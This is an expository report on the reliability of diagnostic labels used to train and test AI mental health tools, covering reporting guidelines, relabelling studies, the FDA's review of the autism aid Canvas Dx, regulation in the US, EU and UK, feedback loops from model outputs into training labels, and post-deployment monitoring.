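Two current guidelines list what researchers should disclose about tests like these. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) came out of a consensus process with more than 240 participants. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers prediction models, including diagnostic ones.

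*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires researchers to state who labelled the data and how experienced they were. Researchers must also explain their choice of reference standard and its cut-offs, whether the people who applied it knew the model's results, and how indeterminate cases were handled. They must report what other diagnoses the people without the target condition had, which would show whether a depression test used only healthy controls.

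In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, and how the model performed in the important ones. If the outcome depends on someone's judgement, researchers should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics.

A third document, PROBAST+AI, is a tool for judging a study's risk of bias. One of its questions is whether the assessors determined the outcome without knowing the information the model uses. Many psychiatric studies would fail on this question because the model analyses the same interview the clinician used to make the diagnosis. With two interviews per patient, researchers can give the model one and take the label from the other.

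None of the three has an item that specifically requires studies to report how well the raters agreed. A study could describe its psychiatrists' training in detail and complete every item without reporting that their kappa was 0.28. A good PROBAST+AI rating for the outcome therefore doesn't show that the label is reliable. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review that used the tool, rated at least five studies at high overall risk of bias, but at least six at low risk for how they defined and assessed the outcome.

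### Two attempts at better labels

Two studies from autumn 2026 checked or replaced doubtful labels. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) collected posts from the social network Bluesky and used the language model Llama 3 8B to label 8,346 of them for suicidal thoughts and 9,988 for whether the writer was disclosing a mental health problem. Two people then independently labelled a sample from each set and settled their differences by discussion.

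| | Suicidal thoughts | Mental health disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with two human ratings | 276 | 250 |
| Kappa between the two people | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Kappa between Llama and the agreed human label | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Llama's false positives | 2 | 110 |
| Llama's false negatives | 29 | 1 |

Llama missed 29 of the 65 posts that human annotators considered suicidal. On the broader task it made the opposite mistake, counting awareness campaigns, jokes and posts about other people as personal disclosures. The best classifier trained on Llama's disclosure labels reached an F1 of 0.905, but those labels scored only 0.431 against the human ones, so the classifier had mostly learned to reproduce Llama's labels.

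The two people who labeled the posts worked in computing and had no clinical training, so their agreed label isn't a diagnosis either. They judged each post without the surrounding conversation. The researchers had found the posts by keyword search, which misses people who express distress in other words. Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend against using the disclosure labels for automated intervention.

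In the other study, *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect dementia and mild cognitive impairment from recorded speech. Of their 720 training participants, 684 came from outside clinics, so nobody on the project had verified their diagnoses. The researchers replaced the training labels with new ones based on the participants' scores on tests of attention, memory and executive function (planning and mental control), then tested the models on 150 other people whom clinics had diagnosed.

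The best relabelling rule compared memory scores with those of healthy participants and also used a short cognitive screening test where one was available. On one speech task, F1 for separating impaired from healthy people rose from 0.70 to 0.83. On another, F1 for separating dementia, mild impairment and health rose from 0.54 to 0.66. These were the largest gains, and the average gains across tasks were 0.083 and 0.069. The same rule also improved results on three other datasets, by 0.04 to 0.09. But relabelling based on attention or executive function, with cut-offs from an earlier study, lowered F1 on those datasets by 0.08 to 0.12.

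The test diagnoses came from clinics and did not depend on the new labels, which is an important strength of the design. However, clinics also use cognitive tests to diagnose dementia, so part of the gain may come from copying the clinics' method more closely. The dementia patients in the test averaged 78 years old and the healthy people 69, so the models could have picked up signs of age. Pahar and colleagues also excluded multilingual participants because current systems handle their speech poorly. Depression would be harder to relabel in this way because no performance test measures low mood as directly as a memory test measures memory.

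### What a small sample can show

Some developers may find two clinical interviews per patient too expensive. For such projects, Shani and Stade propose an "n+1" approach, in which researchers take one step beyond the measurement they had planned. A developer with 5,000 patients and one label each could choose 100 at random for a second interview. At 90 minutes each, these interviews would take 150 hours of clinicians' time.

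If clinicians diagnosed depression in 30% of the 100 patients and kappa was 0.50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.69. That would rule out labels that are almost random or almost perfect, but could not distinguish a kappa of 0.40 from one of 0.60. With 400 patients, the interval would narrow to about 0.40 to 0.60. If 20 of the original 100 belonged to a minority group with the same kappa and rate of diagnosis, the interval for that group would be too wide to be useful, running from about 0.07 to 0.93.

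A small sample is much better at revealing large, one-sided errors. The 250 double-rated Bluesky posts were enough to show that 110 of Llama's 152 positive labels were wrong. A few reliable labels can also help set a threshold, as they did for Lin's language models. But double rating won't expose mistakes that both raters make, and a sample of 100 will include only two or three people with a disorder that affects 2% of patients.

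The 100 patients to be rechecked should be a random sample from the test set, where errors in the labels distort every score the developer reports. Rechecking only the patients about whom the model and the label disagree might save effort, but it would favour the model. It could turn the model's apparent errors into correct answers but would never uncover cases in which the model and the label agree but are both wrong.

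## What do regulators check, and what should be watched once a system is in use?

A careful developer could run all the tests described above, but regulators require less. The clearest example of what a regulator has accepted is Canvas Dx, the American company Cognoa's diagnostic aid for autism spectrum disorder (ASD). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in June 2021.

### How Canvas Dx was tested

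Doctors can prescribe Canvas Dx for children aged 18 months to six years when a parent or clinician is worried about the child's development. A parent answers questions in a phone app and uploads home videos, an analyst answers questions about the videos, and the doctor fills in another questionnaire. An algorithm turns all this into a number from 1 to 6. The device gives a "positive" result if the number is above an upper threshold, a "negative" result if it is below a lower one, and no result otherwise.

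Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid* reproduces the FDA's summary of the main trial, which ran at 14 American sites. A specialist examined each child and applied the DSM-5 criteria. A second specialist reviewed the child's medical history and a video of the examination. The first specialist had been told not to reveal any conclusion in the video. If the two disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided. The parents and doctors did not know the device's result.

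This design is stronger than many in the field, because the specialists and the device used separate observations of the child. But the second specialist watched the same examination as the first instead of conducting a separate one. The FDA's summary also doesn't report how often the specialists disagreed. The labels are probably less noisy than those for depression, since the autism diagnosis had a kappa of 0.69 in the DSM-5 field trials.

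Of 711 children enrolled, 425 completed both assessments:

| Canvas Dx result | Autism, according to specialists | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

When the device gave an answer, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 79%. But it gave no answer for 68% of the children. When those children are included, it identified 52% of the autistic children and correctly cleared 18% of the others. To meet the trial's targets, more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct. The device passed with 81% and 98%. The company had to measure how often the device gave no result, but the trial set no limit on that rate.

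*Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that a change of thresholds in 2023 increased the number of definite results from Canvas Dx. The review *Digital Mental Health* describes 254 real-world cases, of which 63% received a definite result.

The newest study, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026), is much smaller, with 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. The device gave an answer for 22 of them (79%), and 16 of its 17 positive results (94%) matched the specialist's diagnosis, compared with 81% in the trial. Specificity was almost the same (80%), so the improvement comes mainly from the clinic's higher share of autistic patients (68%, compared with 29% in the trial). This also explains part of the higher answer rate. At the trial's answer rates for autistic and non-autistic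 children, the device would have answered for about 43% of the clinic's patients. The new thresholds probably explain much of the remaining difference.

### What the American rule leaves out

The FDA's order in the Federal Register (2022) sets the requirements for this type of device. A manufacturer must measure sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, using "a reference method of diagnosis". The label must explain how the manufacturer chose the cut-offs and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic. The order doesn't specify a reference method, and it doesn't require manufacturers to give a figure for agreement between clinicians or to show that the diagnosis is a valid category.

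The FDA takes its diagnostic categories from the DSM. Its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) defines mental illness as any disorder that meets the DSM-5 definition. The summary also states that the FDA has authorised no AI device for mental health, yet it lists autism aids among the agency's mental health diagnostics. This inconsistency may arise because the FDA's neurology panel handles Canvas Dx, an AI aid for diagnosing autism.

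Regulators have a reasonable case for leaving the validity of diagnoses to psychiatrists. Families at the Washington clinic were waiting more than a year for an autism assessment, and a device that reproduces a specialist's diagnosis could get a child help sooner, even if the diagnostic category is flawed. But this benefit depends on what happens after the diagnosis, which the Canvas Dx trial did not measure.

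The FDA can also authorise a device that takes a measurement without making a diagnosis. Its summary describes devices that record attention and impulsivity during a task. Doctors use them when assessing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the devices do not determine whether a patient has it. A developer of a symptom-dimension model might be able to make a similar claim, that the model measures symptoms but does not diagnose a disorder.

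### Generative AI

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical chatbot that treats major depression, and what would change if it diagnosed depression without a clinician. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), no generative AI device for mental health had yet been authorised. The committee said autonomous diagnosis would require "high diagnostic concordance with clinicians", large randomised trials, proven ways to rule out other conditions, and a way to stop or call for help when the system was uncertain.

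Ruling out other conditions would matter for Nadia, whose diabetes might explain her exhaustion. High concordance is harder to demand for depression, because even a model that was always right would often disagree with clinicians as inconsistent as those in the field trials. A company could raise its concordance by copying clinicians' shared mistakes, or it could use a more reliable reference standard. The chief executive of Kintsugi, which was developing software to detect depression from people's voices, told the committee that the company validated its measures against structured clinical interviews.

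The FDA next published a discussion paper in August 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes two possible comparators for questions with no single correct answer: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". Both would be risky in psychiatry, because doctors can share the same mistake, as they did in Boberg's schizophrenia cases. The discussion paper also treats false confidence on contested information as a safety failure, which could favour a model whose answers state when experts disagree.

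FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor policy, so nothing in it is binding. The comment period closed in October, and the law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA does not review.

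### Europe and Britain

In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis generally counts as a medical device, and an outside body usually has to assess it before sale. Under EU guidance from 2020, manufacturers should show a "valid clinical association" between the software's output and the condition it is meant to detect. This is closer to a test of validity than the American rule. But manufacturers can use existing clinical guidelines as evidence, and the guidance takes the condition itself for granted.

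The EU's AI Act of 2024 more usefully requires developers of high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, to examine their assumptions about what their data measure. A company that used billing codes as labels for depression would have to examine its assumption that the codes identify depressed people. The Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to limit harmful feedback loops. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has since proposed delaying and loosening them.

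The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance in 2025 on which digital mental health tools count as medical devices. Whether a tool counts depends mainly on its purpose and functions. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. These duties cover the device's safety and performance, but they do not set a minimum kappa (agreement between clinicians beyond chance) for the diagnoses used as training labels.

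### When a model's answer becomes a label

In April 2025, the FDA approved a plan that lets Cognoa retrain Canvas Dx, adjust its thresholds and add questions, using data from real patients. The company doesn't need a new clearance for each change if it follows the plan. The clearance document, FDA (2025), requires the company to evaluate every change, but the public summary doesn't say who will diagnose the children in the new data.

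Doctors in ordinary practice can see the device's result before they make a diagnosis. The device also gives them a report that matches the child's behaviour to the DSM-5 criteria. In the Washington study, clinicians filled in one of the device's questionnaires, and the methods section does not mention hiding the device's result from the specialists. Some of the agreement may therefore have arisen because the device influenced the diagnosis. If a developer used such diagnoses as training labels, the next model would learn partly from the previous model's answers.

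Suppose 100 depressed patients complain mainly of tiredness, as Nadia does, and doctors working alone diagnose depression in 40 of them. A model trained on those records answers "no" for all 100, because most patients like them have no diagnosis. Doctors then start seeing the model's answer before they decide, and they diagnose depression in only 20 of the 100. The model's agreement with the records rises from 60% to 80%, although the doctors now miss 80 depressed patients instead of 60. A model trained on the new records would learn that depression is even rarer among tired patients.

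The size of this effect is invented, but the mechanism is plausible. A doctor might keep a model's suggestion just as clinicians may keep a colleague's earlier diagnosis. At the FDA meeting, Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone would not stop people from trusting a machine too much.

To limit a model's influence on the labels later used to retrain and test it, developers can record the doctor's provisional diagnosis before showing the model's answer. The record should also state whether the doctor saw that answer and which model version produced it. The safest labels come from clinicians who have not seen the model's answer.

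### Could AI fix the categories in place?

AI might entrench today's diagnoses, both through the feedback loop and because the data already depend on them. One expert whom Starke and colleagues interviewed said that psychiatry would have to fundamentally question its symptom-based classification before AI could play a larger role.

Regulation adds to the pressure to build products around a single diagnosis. Once the FDA has authorised a new type of device, a competitor can usually get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent. A second autism aid could therefore be cleared as equivalent to Canvas Dx, but a model that sorted children by the support they need might require a new classification. The FDA's advisers also considered a chatbot for several "sadness-related" conditions riskier than one for depression alone, with good reason, since it would have more ways to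 miss a second disorder. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, warned the committee against rigid, diagnosis-specific rules and asked it to take comorbidity into account.

A widely used system could also reveal where the categories fail. Another of Starke's experts hoped large datasets would reveal new groups of patients. The cases where Canvas Dx gives no definite result might help too. In the Washington study, four of the six children without a definite result had other reported conditions, such as a language disorder or developmental delay. Six children are too few to draw conclusions from, but if thousands of similar children fell between the thresholds, researchers would have a reason to ask whether the boundary of autism is in the right place. The evidence would be stronger if those children also needed different help.

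The diagnostic categories seem more likely to become entrenched unless somebody works against it, because entrenchment requires only that developers keep using the diagnoses in the records. To find faults in the categories, developers would have to keep the individual answers, the cases without a result and the later outcomes, and let outside researchers study them.

### When the manual changes

The American Psychiatric Association is planning to update the DSM continually. A model could then become less accurate because the definition of a disorder has changed, even if the software and the patients have not.

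Suppose a depression model correctly flags the 300 patients in every 1,000 who have at least five symptoms and meet the other criteria. A revision of the diagnostic criteria then raises the minimum to six symptoms, and only 200 of the 300 patients have that many. The model still flags all 300, so the share of its flags that are correct falls from 100% to 67%. If the model's score closely tracks the number of symptoms, the developer can raise the threshold. If the revision replaces one symptom with another, the developer may have to collect new data and retrain the model.

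Autism already went through a larger change in 2013, when the DSM-5 merged several diagnoses, including Asperger's disorder, into autism spectrum disorder. If a developer combined records from before and after that change, the data would include children with similar behaviour but different labels.

Current approval rules could miss such a change. The FDA's clearance for Canvas Dx requires a new submission if the company makes a major change to the intended use, or changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But a new diagnostic manual could change what "autism" means without the company changing anything. The developer should therefore retest the model after each relevant revision, using patients diagnosed under the new criteria, and the regulator should then decide whether the original approval still applies. Unless records show which version of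 the manual each clinician used, a change in definition could be mistaken for a decline in the model's performance.

### What to monitor

Tests before release can't establish how a model will perform in use. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA has asked for ideas on tracking changes in AI devices, because static tests are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions.

The table separates American legal requirements from recommendations and from steps that follow from the evidence on labels:

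| What to watch | Who should act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms and product problems | Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the device report certain events to the FDA | Required |
| Major changes outside an approved plan | The manufacturer seeks new clearance | Required |
| Declining performance and use beyond the intended purpose | The manufacturer investigates and corrects the problem | Recommended by the FDA's advisers for AI therapy devices |
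| Share of patients flagged or given no result, by site and group | The clinic reports changes, and the manufacturer looks for the cause | Inferred |
| How often clinicians override the model, and why | The clinic reviews a sample of cases | Inferred |
| Later changes of diagnosis | The clinic and manufacturer follow patients with every kind of result | Inferred |
| Symptoms, daily functioning and access to care | The clinic measures them, and the manufacturer combines results across sites | Symptom tracking recommended by the advisers for AI therapy devices; the rest inferred |
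| A new version of the diagnostic manual | The manufacturer retests, and the regulator reviews the approval | Inferred |

These measures can be misleading on their own. If clinicians override 20% of a model's answers one year and 5% the next, the model may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped checking it. Independent interviews with a random sample of patients, including some the model did not flag, would help show which happened. A sudden rise in the share of patients flagged could mean that more people are ill, or that a software update has shifted the scores, as happened with Lin's language-model raters.

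Some patients diagnosed with depression will later be found to have bipolar disorder even without AI, so a clinic tracking changed diagnoses needs to know how often this happened before it introduced the model. The FDA lists as a risk that a false positive from an autism diagnosis aid could delay the diagnosis of another condition. To detect such delays, someone has to follow the children the device labelled autistic as well as those it labelled not autistic.

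A single clinic often has too few patients to do this. In the Washington study, only five of the children who received a definite result did not have autism, so the 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 38% to 96%, which is compatible with both a poor device and an excellent one. Manufacturers therefore need to pool results from many sites, but also report each site separately so that pooling does not hide a local problem.

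Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should be in charge of monitoring. Jacobson wanted developers to test their systems continually while the FDA audited the process. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent organisations to take part, and researchers from MIT asked for access so that outsiders could run their own tests. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that companies should have to address declining performance before approval. Outside testing is especially important for disputed diagnoses, because a manufacturer that checks its model only against the records may be measuring the model's own influence on doctors.
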